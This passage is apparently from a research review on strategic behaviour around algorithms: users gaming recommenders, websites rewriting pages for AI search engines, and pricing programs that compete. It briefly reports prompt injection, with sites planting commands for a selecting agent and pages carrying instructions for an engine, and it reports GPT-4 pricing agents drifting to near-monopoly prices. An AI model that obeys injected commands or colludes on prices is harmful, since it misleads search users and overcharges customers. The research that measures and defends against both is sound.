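The difficulty arises when the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter that makes films it has labelled toxic one-tenth as likely to appear, and these happen to be the eight horror films the user likes and the four comedies the user dislikes. The table shows the average payoff to the user and the platform under three clicking rules.

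| The user clicks on | Current algorithm | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything enjoyable | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Enjoyable horror films only | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Enjoyable comedies only | 0.59 | 0.93 |

In the platform's data, a user clicks on 80% of horror films and never on comedies. A model based on this data predicts the current click rate correctly but forecasts a slight fall to 0.78 with the filter, so the platform would probably drop the idea. But with the filter, the user would switch to clicking on comedies, and the click rate would rise to 0.93 once the platform had relearned the user's habits.

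Better modelling does not remove the problem. Cen and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that even a platform able to represent any pattern of clicks can make forecasts that are about as wrong as possible for an algorithm almost identical to its current one. A user who is nearly indifferent between two clicking rules may switch after a tiny change. The theorem shows only that such cases exist and gives little indication of how often they occur. Adding a user model to the list can also backfire. If the new model fits the horror-only clicks better but leads to a worse feed, the user loses a useful signal and may turn to a clicking rule that earns the platform less.

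A platform could instead track something that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause on each post, but that works only until users find out. Cen and colleagues prefer algorithms that give users no reason to strategise and guarantee them a minimum payoff. They suggest that platforms offer users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

### An experiment with a music player

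In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way by building a music player and recruiting 750 people online. They analysed data from 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so differences in the music could not explain differences in their behaviour.

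In the experiment, half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the other half believed that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, some participants were also told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others were told that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were given no details.

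| Comparison | Change per session | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Told about likes, against no details | 2.9 more likes and dislikes | 0.7 |
| Told about listening time, against no details | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes | 0.7 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | 3.6 more likes and dislikes | 0.7 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | 3.0 more skips within five seconds | 0.97 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | 6.9 more clicks on other controls | 2.6 |

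Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The evidence that people also varied their listening time to send a signal was weaker and not statistically significant.

Some participants may have done what they thought they were being asked to do. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time used the like button less, although their instructions never mentioned the button. But telling people that listening time now matters more also implies that likes matter less. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence, because that description didn't indicate which buttons to press. This effect was also larger among people who often use music services, who have more to gain from good recommendations.

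One result fits the theory less well. The experiment found no clear sign that the description of the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected recommendations, although it should have if people adapt in order to shape what they are recommended. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants came to the experiment with habits from services such as Spotify.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategising on platforms they use. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked, hoping to hear more punk. The 47% is rough because it averages ten rounds of classification by ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The study also did not measure whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations, which the film example assumes.

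### How far ahead a user must plan

People don't always act on what they value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose deliberate side decides whether to start an item, while their impulsive side decides how long to stay. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. This person listens for longer when the singer's songs are played, so a platform that maximises listening time has an incentive to play them.

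In this game, users move first by committing to how often they will accept each kind of item. The algorithm has enough data to determine these habits, and it responds by recommending whatever has the highest expected engagement. The user's type is unknown at first, but each acceptance or refusal provides evidence of it.

Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8, and that the algorithm recommends the singer first because many other users want those songs. A listener who always accepts gets 8 each time. One who refuses the first recommendation gets nothing that time, but reveals a preference for calm music and gets 10 each time afterwards. After T recommendations the totals are 8T and 10(T − 1), so refusing is better only if the listener plans over more than five recommendations.

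Shirali derives the general condition with a discount factor γ, the weight a user gives to the next step relative to the present one. The user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the reward from the more valuable item and r(a) the reward from the more tempting one. If the singer were worth 9.5 instead of 8, the required horizon would be 20. The closer the temptation comes to what the user really wants, the more foresight it takes to escape, although each song then costs the user less.

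Listeners with shorter horizons accept the singer indefinitely. This equilibrium harms them, since they get 8 each time when one refusal would bring them 10, and leading the game does not protect them. If users of the same type are common enough, however, they may not need to refuse anything, though they must still be prepared to turn the singer down. The algorithm serves them calm music from the start when their share of all users, multiplied by the time they spend on calm music, at least matches the pull of everyone else towards the singer.

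A button for showing disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose the listener stays ten minutes with the singer and five with calm music, and pressing the button lowers the listener's utility by 1. The listener can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time, which is worth about 4 − 1 = 3 while the algorithm is learning, instead of 0 from always refusing the singer. The required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. Some refusal is still necessary, because even an algorithm that has exact information about the listener's preferences will keep playing the singer if that increases listening time.

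The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. Shirali has not tested the model on people, so the horizons are useful for comparing designs but do not predict how long anyone would have to hold out.

### Acting together to change other people's feeds

A recommender also uses each person's clicks to guess what similar people want, so users can affect other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, examine when such campaigns work. In their online survey, 32 of 100 users said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence someone else's feed.

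The recommender summarises a table of ratings by its main patterns. Each pattern has a weight, called a singular value, and the recommender discards any pattern whose weight is no higher than a cutoff. This can remove the preferences of a small group with unusual tastes. For example, if 100 readers like only book A, 100 like only book B, and four like only book C, all with ratings of 5, the patterns for A and B each have a weight of 5 × √100 = 50, but the one for C has a weight of only 5 × √4 = 10. With a cutoff of 20, the recommender discards the pattern for C and offers C's four fans a popular book they don't want.

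Suppose that 18 of the mainstream readers, nine from each camp, rate C at 4.5. Three patterns remain, and the weakest has a weight of about 20.6, so the recommender keeps it. The four fans get C, and everyone else still gets their favourite, which they rate at 5. With only 16 participants, the weight is about 19.8 and the campaign fails. It also fails if 100 people join but rate C at only 1. If the participants rate C at 6, the recommender starts offering it to them too.

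Fedorova and colleagues give general conditions that guarantee success for an item that only a minority group likes, when its fans like nothing else. Let k participants each give the item a rating of η. This rating must be lower than every mainstream user's rating of their own favourite, and the cutoff, α, must satisfy

α² < min(σ², kη² + s) − ηv√n.

Here σ is the weight of the weakest mainstream pattern, s is the sum of squares of the item's existing ratings, n is the number of popular items, and v is the highest total rating the participants give any one of them. The cutoff must also be high enough to have hidden the minority's tastes in the first place.

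These conditions are stricter than necessary. In the example, they guarantee success only with at least 70 participants, although 18 are enough. A campaign might still work when no rating satisfies them, but it has no guarantee. Even a successful campaign helps only the fans of the chosen item, and other minority readers may still get books they don't want. Participants also need good estimates of the cutoff and of other people's tastes, which platforms rarely publish.

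The campaign can help the platform it was meant to protest against. If the platform's metric is total engagement, the 18 extra ratings raise it by 81, from 1,020 to 1,101. Users are also better off as measured by the quality of recommendations, but that measure leaves out the time participants spend on a book they don't care for.

Fedorova and colleagues also used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users' histories to choose two of four young-adult books for each reader. They then altered the data to look as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added one of ten neglected titles to their shelf and engaged with other work by at least one of the authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended the neglected titles in 47 of the 149 test cases in which the reader really had shelved one. After the smallest version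 of the campaign, it recommended them in 145.

Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%, but that is a weak check for side effects. The wrong answers in the accuracy test were random books, so the test would seldom show whether the model had started recommending the ten titles to people who didn't want them. The campaign was also far larger than any real one is likely to be. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work as well, but did not test this.

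### An agent that chooses among platforms

Instead of trying to train one platform, users could also have their own software compare several. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal agent that asks competing platforms for recommendations and picks one for the user. Platforms might then compete by exaggerating the value of their items. In the paper's model, each item has a true value between 0 and 1, and a platform can report any value from the true one up to 1.

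If the agent believes the platforms' reports, every platform reporting 1 is an equilibrium, because a platform that reported less would only lower its chance of being chosen. The agent then chooses at random, so the user gets the mean of the platforms' values on average. With three platforms worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that mean is 0.5, so a user who started with the best platform would do better to stay there.

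The proposed remedy is for the agent to track how much each platform exaggerates. After the user consumes an item, the agent compares the item's true value with the platform's report and adjusts the correction it subtracts from that platform's future reports. This works even if no platform ever becomes honest, as long as each exaggerates consistently. When all three keep reporting 1, the corrections approach 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which recovers the true values.

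Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's average gain over staying with the original platform is at least

G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν).

G is the gain the user would get if the agent knew every true value, n is the number of platforms, and T is the number of interactions. ν sets the randomness in the agent's choices, and Ψ is a loss from learning that depends on this randomness and on how quickly the corrections adjust. The last term depends on δ, the largest amount by which any platform's exaggeration to a given user varies over time.

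At the paper's default settings, ν is 0.1 and Ψ is about 13.4. With ten platforms, a potential gain of 0.1 and perfectly steady exaggeration, the guarantee takes effect after about 1,340 interactions. If the exaggeration varies by as much as 0.02, the last term cancels the whole gain and no number of interactions is enough. Steadiness is a demanding condition, because a platform that adapts to the agent has an incentive to vary its reports. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns an item's exact value once the user has consumed it.

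More choice can hurt users at first. Suppose a user's original platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is worth 1, and 98 others are worth 0, but all 100 report a value of 1. Even an agent that fully corrects for each platform's report after one try gives the user an average value of at most 0.03 over the first 50 interactions.

In simulations with 128 users and 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, the corrections produced an average gain of 0.048 after 4,096 rounds (95% interval 0.039 to 0.058). The average user was still behind after 64 rounds, and about a third of users were worse off at the end. These platforms varied their reports too much for the theorem's guarantee to apply, so the corrections can help even when its conditions aren't met.

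A second set of simulations used musical instruments from Amazon, grouped into virtual platforms. The corrections again helped, but the interval for the gain over the original platform ran from −0.016 to 0.0004. The best item from all 16 platforms was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, and randomness in the agent's choices reduced the gain by 0.046, so even perfect knowledge of the true values would have left users slightly worse off. With less random choices, the average gain was positive, though its interval still included zero. The results also depend on the measure of an item's value to the user. The main test used the similarity between a product's description and the user's past purchases, but the average gain was positive when a model trained on actual ratings was used instead.

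## AI search engines and the websites that rewrite themselves for them

A personal agent that compares platforms has to rely partly on what the platforms report about themselves. AI search engines have a similar problem with websites. They return a written answer that cites the pages it draws on, instead of a list of links. A website's metric is its exposure, roughly the share of the answer based on its pages, with early citations counting more. The people affected are the search engine's users.

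### How a page gets into an answer

Most of these engines first retrieve a few candidate pages. A language model then reads them and writes a response with citations. The model draws on some pages much more than others, so a site can gain exposure by changing its text to suit the model. Website owners call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of search engine optimisation.

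Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, automated the process with a system called AutoGEO. For each training question, it finds the two retrieved pages that differ most in exposure and prompts a language model to explain the difference. Further prompts condense thousands of these explanations into a list of rules, and a model rewrites pages to follow them. Many of the rules describe ordinary good writing, such as covering a topic comprehensively or explaining causes. The rules for shopping questions favour step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations.

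In the tests, each question came with five candidate pages, and AutoGEO rewrote one of them. On research questions answered by a Gemini model, that page's average share of the answer rose from 20% to 44%. The best of the older methods, which only polishes the prose, raised it to 28%. The combined share of the other four pages must have dropped from about 80% to 56%, which gives their owners a reason to rewrite too.

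In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe rewriting pages for AI search engines as a zero-sum contest. They trained a model to read the competing pages before choosing a combination of 15 strategies, such as adding statistics or quotations. Against rivals that had not optimised, the model raised a page's share from 20.0% to 32.6%, compared with 27.2% for AutoGEO on the same engine. Its advantage declined as more rivals optimised, though more slowly than that of other methods. If all five site owners became equally skilled, each would average a 20% share again and would have paid for the rewriting. Readers might still gain if the sites competed by making their pages more useful.

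### Winner-takes-all against a proportional share

How hard sites compete depends on how the engine divides exposure. Suppose two sites compete for exposure worth 1, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from a site's gain. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the site that makes more effort gets all the exposure. As in the clickbait contest, the only equilibrium is mixed, and each site chooses its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 1 equally likely.

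Now suppose that the engine divides exposure in proportion to effort. A site that makes effort x against a rival's y earns

x/(x + y) − x.

If a site spends x on effort and its rival spends y, each extra unit of effort costs 1 and raises the site's share at a rate of y/(x + y)², so its best response is x = √y − y. Both sites are at their best response when each spends 1/4, which gives each half the exposure and a profit of 1/4. A site that moved alone to 0.3 would reduce its profit to about 0.245, and one that moved to 0.2 would reduce it to about 0.244. The equilibrium is also stable. If one site starts at 0.04 and the two take turns responding, their successive efforts are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.2499, approaching 1/4.

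| Rule | Total effort | Higher of the two efforts | Each site's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (average) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Proportional share | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Users do better under the rule that never settles if the extra effort makes pages more relevant. When that effort goes into keyword stuffing, the rule doubles the wasted effort without helping users.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, study a richer version of this contest. They represent each page as a point in a space of possible content. Each publisher starts with a page it would like to keep and pays a cost for moving away from it. The engine's answer is also a point, a weighted average of the publishers' pages and the engine's own estimate of what the user wants. Pages closer to the answer earn more exposure. Publishers take turns,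 and each makes any change that improves its own result. Dekel and colleagues compare three rules for dividing exposure:

- **Winner-takes-all** gives all the exposure to the page closest to the answer.
- **Softmax** gives each page a share proportional to a score that falls smoothly with distance.
- **Linear** starts from equal shares and adjusts each one by how much closer the page is than its rivals are on average.

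Only the linear rule comes with a guarantee that publishers will eventually stop editing their pages, and it holds only if the engine builds its answer from every publisher's page and publishers ignore gains below some minimum size. Whenever a publisher edits its page, a single function, called a potential, changes by exactly as much as that publisher's own result. Every edit worth making therefore raises the potential, which has an upper limit, so the edits must eventually stop. The proof fails when the engine uses only the few pages closest to the question, as most large search systems do, because a small edit can push a page in or out of the selection. Dekel and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the edits go on forever.

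In 500 simulations for each setting, with five publishers and up to 1,000 rounds, the softmax and linear rules always settled when the answer drew on all five pages. Softmax is not guaranteed to settle, however, and can cycle when it is steep enough. Both rules settled less often when the answer drew on fewer pages. Winner-takes-all hardly ever settled, and for some starting positions it has no equilibrium in fixed choices.

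Even so, winner-takes-all generally gave users more relevant answers and citations, because it gave publishers a stronger incentive to change their pages. Under the linear rule with five publishers, a page that moves from a distance of 0.3 to 0.1 while its rivals average 0.3 raises its share from 0.20 to at most 0.24. Under winner-takes-all, the same move could raise its share from 0 to 1. Publishers therefore moved much further from their original pages, which left them worse off but benefited users. But when the engine relied only on the publishers' pages and ignored its own estimate of the user's needs, winner-takes-all produced less relevant answers than the other rules, probably because publishers were moving towards an average of one another's pages and nothing kept that average close to the question.

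A platform that cares mostly about users might therefore prefer the unstable rule. But in this model, a page can gain exposure only by being relevant to the answer, and publishers cannot make false claims. The result does not apply to sites that can raise their exposure by other means.

### A hundred websites and their profiles

Sites can exaggerate more when an engine chooses them before reading any of their pages. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of this called WildRegistry. A user's agent reads short profiles of 100 websites and selects a few to query. Each selected site has its own agent, which searches the site and returns documents, and a final agent decides which documents to cite. Together, the sites hold 18.4 million real web documents. The simulation replays 9,771 real queries, in their original order,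 that 87 clients sent to a research search service over six months.

In the main experiment, ten of the sites were adaptive and the other 90 kept their original profiles. At the end of each day, a language model could revise an adaptive site's profile, while the site's documents stayed the same. The model had access only to that site's record, including the requests the site had received and whether the final agent had cited its documents. It could add a sentence recommending the site for certain kinds of request, using up to eight terms from the record. Academia.edu, for example, added "research" and "sustainability".

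The experiment covered 60 active days and scored 4,675 requests. The ten adaptive sites received 48.6% more exposure than with their original profiles, rising from 5.11 to 7.60 per 100 requests, counting the citations in each answer as 1 in total. The quality of the agent's site selection fell by 1.25 points, from 51.91 to 50.66 out of 100 (95% interval for the loss 0.68 to 1.83). This score compares the five highest-ranked sites with the best possible choice, based on how relevant their documents are.

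The profiles also nearly stopped changing. The average adaptive site changed its advertised terms on 38.9% of the first 20 days but only 2.5% of the last 20. The loop had nearly reached a fixed point where users were slightly worse off than with the original profiles.

Guo and colleagues explain the harm with a simple formula. Suppose that a share α of an answer's exposure moves from a document with relevance r⁻ to another site's document with relevance r⁺. The second site gains α, the first loses α, and the answer's relevance changes by

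α(r⁺ − r⁻).

For example, suppose α is 0.2 and relevance is graded from 0 to 3. Relevance falls by 0.4 if a document graded 1 displaces one graded 3, and rises by 0.4 if the reverse happens. The site that gains exposure gains 0.2 either way, so it has no reason under its own metric to avoid the harmful swap. A site can therefore keep benefiting from a misleading profile, and leave it unchanged, as long as the profile continues to be selected and cited.

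The formula does not predict which kind of swap will be more common. In WildRegistry, the loss came from requests for which none of the ten adaptive sites had anything relevant. Selection quality fell by 2.66 points on those requests and hardly changed on the rest. The overall loss also varied, with two repeats of the 60-day run ending 0.40 and 1.15 points below the same baseline. In a shorter test with a small Qwen model in every role, selection quality was slightly higher with rewriting, at 33.79 compared with 33.42.

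Guo and colleagues call the resting state an "approximate rewriting equilibrium". It is close to performative stability, since the profiles persist under the data they help to produce. The test does not establish a Nash equilibrium, because it showed only that one method of revision had stopped making changes and did not check whether any single site could have gained by using another. The sites probably could have gained as a group. In a separate test on an early part of the request stream, the ten sites planted commands for the selecting agent in their profiles. This brought them 2.38 times as much exposure as ordinary rewriting had, and selection quality fell by a further 6.01 points. A screening program that read new profiles before the agent saw them blocked this tactic completely.

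### Using evidence of past deliveries

The agent in WildRegistry selects sites by what they promise, but the platform also has a record of what they have delivered. Guo and colleagues use this record in a remedy called Delivery-Evidence Credit, which has two parts.

The first, Credit, looks for earlier requests similar to the current one. If the final agent cited a site's document for one of them, and the document's title suits the new request, Credit notes this in the site's profile. The second, Withhold, removes a site from the selection if it has revised its profile and the agent has selected it for at least two comparable requests without the site ever earning a citation. The platform can then fill one vacancy per request with a previously cited site.

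For a request about how fjords form, the agent had ranked WordHippo, a site about words, fourth. WordHippo had returned documents for four similar requests, and none had been cited. Withhold replaced WordHippo with ScienceDirect, which returned a relevant article on fjords.

| Over 60 days | Selection quality | Quality of cited documents | Adaptive sites' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
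| Rewriting, no remedy | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Withhold only | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Credit only | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Both | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

With both parts of the remedy in place, selection quality was higher than with the original profiles, and the adaptive sites kept 89.7% of the exposure they had gained by rewriting. The profiles were as stable as before, with changes on only 2.0% of days in the last 20, but they settled at a point where the share of advertised terms with no record of delivery was 43.8% lower.

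Part of the improvement came from the sites' own writing. When Guo and colleagues gave the agent the revised profiles without notes or removals, it chose better from those written under the remedy, by 2.47 points on average. Sites receive more requests on topics where they have delivered, so they have more successful topics to mention when they next revise their profiles.

The comparison with the original profiles is uneven because the agent had no notes about past deliveries in that run. Some of the remedy's advantage may come from giving the agent more information, since the notes could have improved selection even if no site had rewritten its profile.

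Language models also fill nearly every role in WildRegistry. In the main run, DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the sites, searched them, cited the documents and rewrote the profiles, while GPT-4o graded relevance. A human grader checked 96 of GPT-4o's judgements and gave the same grade 58% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single grade, and the two agreed much better on whether a document helped to answer the request at all. WildRegistry counts a citation as a successful delivery, but a citation shows only that a model used the document, not that a person found the answer helpful.

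The effect on finished answers also seems small. In the 60-day run, the remedy raised the average correctness score that GPT-4o-mini gave written answers from 4.554 to 4.571. There is better evidence that the remedy improves selection quality, which rose with all three models that Guo and colleagues tried and with a different set of ten adaptive sites.

Real sites can also rewrite their documents. In a 30-day test that allowed this, the adaptive sites' exposure was 33.7% higher than when they could change only their profiles. The remedy still improved selection quality, from 50.94 to 51.97, but reduced the sites' exposure from 6.94 to 5.42.

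### Must rewriting make answers worse?

Wu and colleagues argue that optimisation need not lower the quality of answers. When AutoGEO had rewritten one of the five candidate pages, the Gemini engine's answers to research questions scored slightly higher for clarity (62.0 instead of 60.1), insight (53.8 instead of 51.1) and faithfulness to sources (97.0 instead of 96.1). Two hostile methods, including one that plants instructions in the page, brought less exposure and lowered clarity and insight. On a Claude engine, AutoGEO again improved clarity and insight, but the faithfulness score fell from 96.5 to 85.0.

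Rules that favour thorough, well-explained pages may help readers as well as site owners. However, Wu and colleagues tested one rewritten page at a time, in a single round, so the test did not show how rival sites or the engine would respond.

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) used AutoGEO to rewrite pages for shopping questions over five rounds, while the engine warned its language model about manipulative text. The early edits were mild, but the pages gradually accumulated unsupported claims and invented details. Both the pages and the engine's answers ended up worse than they would have been without rewriting.

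Repeated rewriting does not always have this result. In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), creators pursue only ranking for 20 rounds. The simulation covers six areas, including shopping, news and debate, with 20 questions in each. Each round, a Gemini model ranks the pages. A statistical model then compares the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and the number of quotations, and picks the five that best distinguish them. Finally, a GPT model rewrites about 29% of the lower-ranked pages to resemble the top-ranked ones. Gao and colleagues told it to preserve the facts and invent nothing.

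A Claude model scored the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Average quality held steady in several areas and rose in retail. But the correlation between a page's quality and its resemblance to the winners fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. For general web questions, it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. This is probably because weaker pages copy the features of better ones, which makes those features a poorer guide to quality. The result resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law.

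To check whether rewriting alone caused the decline, Gao and colleagues repeated the process with randomly chosen features as targets. The correlation rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate, and fell by 0.036 in news. In the main simulation, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 respectively. The debate comparison is weak because the control's correlation began at only 0.009, which left little room for it to fall. News is a fairer test because the control began at 0.221, higher than the main simulation's 0.164, and still fell by much less.

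The instruction to preserve facts may partly explain why quality held up. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them and no sign that the problem grew over time. But the ranking model in the simulation never changed, so the creators never had to adapt to a defence. Gao and colleagues do not claim that the process had settled after 20 rounds.

An engine that tries to penalise manipulation has a further difficulty, because good pages may share some of the same surface features. In the model that Xu and colleagues use, the engine's best penalty for manipulative features is

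max(0, (B − Cρ)/D).

B is the benefit of taking exposure away from manipulators, and ρ is the correlation between manipulation and quality. C sets the harm from penalising good pages by mistake, and D sets how quickly the returns to a heavier penalty diminish. If B is 0.3, C is 0.5 and D is 1, the best penalty is 0.2 when ρ is 0.2 and zero when ρ is 0.6 or more. When ρ is that high, the engine stops penalising manipulation, and sites have no particular reason to improve their pages.

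Xu and colleagues propose rewarding checkable content as well as penalising suspicious edits. Their program compares each rewritten page with its earlier version. A page about earbuds, for example, earns credit for drawing attention to an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each bud, if the earlier version contained those facts. It earns nothing for adding "expert-recommended". The program subtracts the credit, up to a limit, from the page's suspicion score and places pages with lower scores earlier in the material the language model reads. A new page has no earlier version, so it cannot earn credit.

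This method scored highest in all nine combinations of three question sets and three engines, but the headline score is a poor measure of users' welfare. The score is the percentage by which the defence reduces a rewritten page's exposure plus the percentage by which the remaining exposure exceeds the original. If rewriting raises a page's exposure from 100 to 120, a defence that restores it to 100 scores 16.7 + 0 = 16.7, while having no defence scores 0 + 20 = 20.

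The direct quality ratings are more informative, and the differences are modest. On shopping questions, answers averaged 0.520 under the new method and 0.506 to 0.515 under three conventional defences. The rewritten pages averaged 0.760 under the new method and 0.724 to 0.741 under the other three. When Xu and colleagues told the rewriting program exactly how the reward worked, the method's headline score fell but stayed well above that of a defence based on warnings alone.

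Guo and colleagues tested a version of this reward on WildRegistry's profiles over 30 days. Selection quality rose only from 51.01 to 51.22, while the adaptive sites' exposure fell from 5.19 to 3.95, below the 4.17 they had with their original profiles. In the same test, Delivery-Evidence Credit raised selection quality to 53.27 and the sites' exposure to 5.99. Comparing a profile with its earlier version can reveal an unsupported addition, but a record of past deliveries helps the agent more in judging which site can answer the next request.

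## Pricing algorithms that compete for the same customers

Online shops, petrol stations and landlords compete on price, and many now let a program set it. The program's metric is its owner's profit. A simple measure of customers' welfare is what a product is worth to them minus what they pay. The programs that raised the price of a book about flies above $23 million followed fixed formulas. Newer ones learn from the results of their pricing, so the prices they settle on are harder to predict.

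### Why sellers undercut, and why they might stop

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 per unit. Ten customers each want one unit, value it at 20 and buy from the cheaper seller, splitting equally if the prices match. A monopolist would charge 20 and earn 100.

If both sellers charge 20, each earns 50. Either could charge 19.99 instead, win all ten customers and earn 99.90. The other would then do better at 19.98, and the undercutting would continue until the price reached the cost of 10. At that price neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, because a higher price loses every customer and a lower one loses money. Economists call this one-round game Bertrand competition. At its Nash equilibrium the sellers earn nothing, and the customers gain the 100 that the sellers would have shared at a price of 20.

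If the products differ a little, a small price cut no longer wins every customer, and the one-round equilibrium price (the "competitive price" from here on) is somewhat above cost. Many experiments use a market with two such sellers and a cost of 1. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.93.

Repetition allows other outcomes. Suppose the two sellers of the identical product set prices every period, and each follows the same rule: charge 20 as long as both have always charged 20, and otherwise charge 10 forever. Let δ be the value today of 1 unit of profit in the next period. A seller who keeps to 20 expects

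50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

A seller who undercuts earns almost 100 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.9, keeping to the high price is worth 500, compared with about 100 for undercutting. If δ is 0.4, it is worth only about 83, so sellers undercut and the high price does not last.

More sellers make a high price harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share to lose. With four sellers, the discount factor δ must be at least 3/4 for the price to hold. Slow detection has a similar effect. If two sellers share the market and one can undercut for ten periods before the other reacts, δ must be at least 0.93. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that pricing programs can detect and respond to a price cut almost at once, which leaves little time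 to profit from it.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. But charging 10 forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and patient sellers can sustain many prices in between. The theory shows that high prices are possible, but it doesn't predict which price two particular programs will reach.

### Programs that learned to punish

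In 2020, Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known demonstration that programs can reach high prices by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of long-run profit estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation. The situation here is the set of prices that both sellers charged recently. After every period, the program moves the relevant estimate towards

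profit just earned + δ × (highest estimate in the new situation).

It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

Two of these programs, which could communicate only through their prices, learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to a price cut with low prices of their own, after which both programs returned to the high price over several periods. This punishment is milder than the rule of charging 10 forever, but it can deter undercutting in the same way.

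Researchers disagree about how much this result proves. The threat of retaliation can keep prices high, but high prices can also arise because a program has not tried enough prices to learn that undercutting rivals is profitable. Later studies found that prices depend heavily on how programs experiment and whether they calculate what other prices would have earned.

Learning was also very slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the Q-learning programs needed about a million periods to converge. At one price change an hour, that would take 114 years.

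### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Pricing software could use the same data to track every rival's prices.

Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred which ones did from sudden changes in their behaviour. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, describe four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each measure, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the breaks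 fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's head office may subsidise new software, but its decision should have little to do with conditions at a single station.

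Adopting the pricing software raised stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by roughly 15% on average. The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, although MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% when announcing a talk by Ershov.

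After every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In an earlier draft of the paper, Assad and colleagues (2021) found that margins started to rise only about a year after all the local stations had adopted the algorithms, as they might if the algorithms were gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

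The study is good evidence of harm to drivers, but how the harm came about is less clear. The researchers could not see which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Some rivals may therefore have used the same program, which could align prices more directly than separate programs learning about each other. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software firms or petrol brands.

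### The wording of an instruction

Language models can set prices without a million periods of practice because their training already included a great deal of writing about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in the market with a competitive price of 1.47, in runs of 300 periods. Every period, each copy received the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Each copy was given its cost but not the demand formula, and its instructions did not mention that the rival was also a program.

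Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for GPT-4, each in 21 runs. Both gave long-run profit as the top priority. One added a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but were much higher under the profit warning, with combined profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, GPT-4 correctly answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference probably came from emphasis, not new information.

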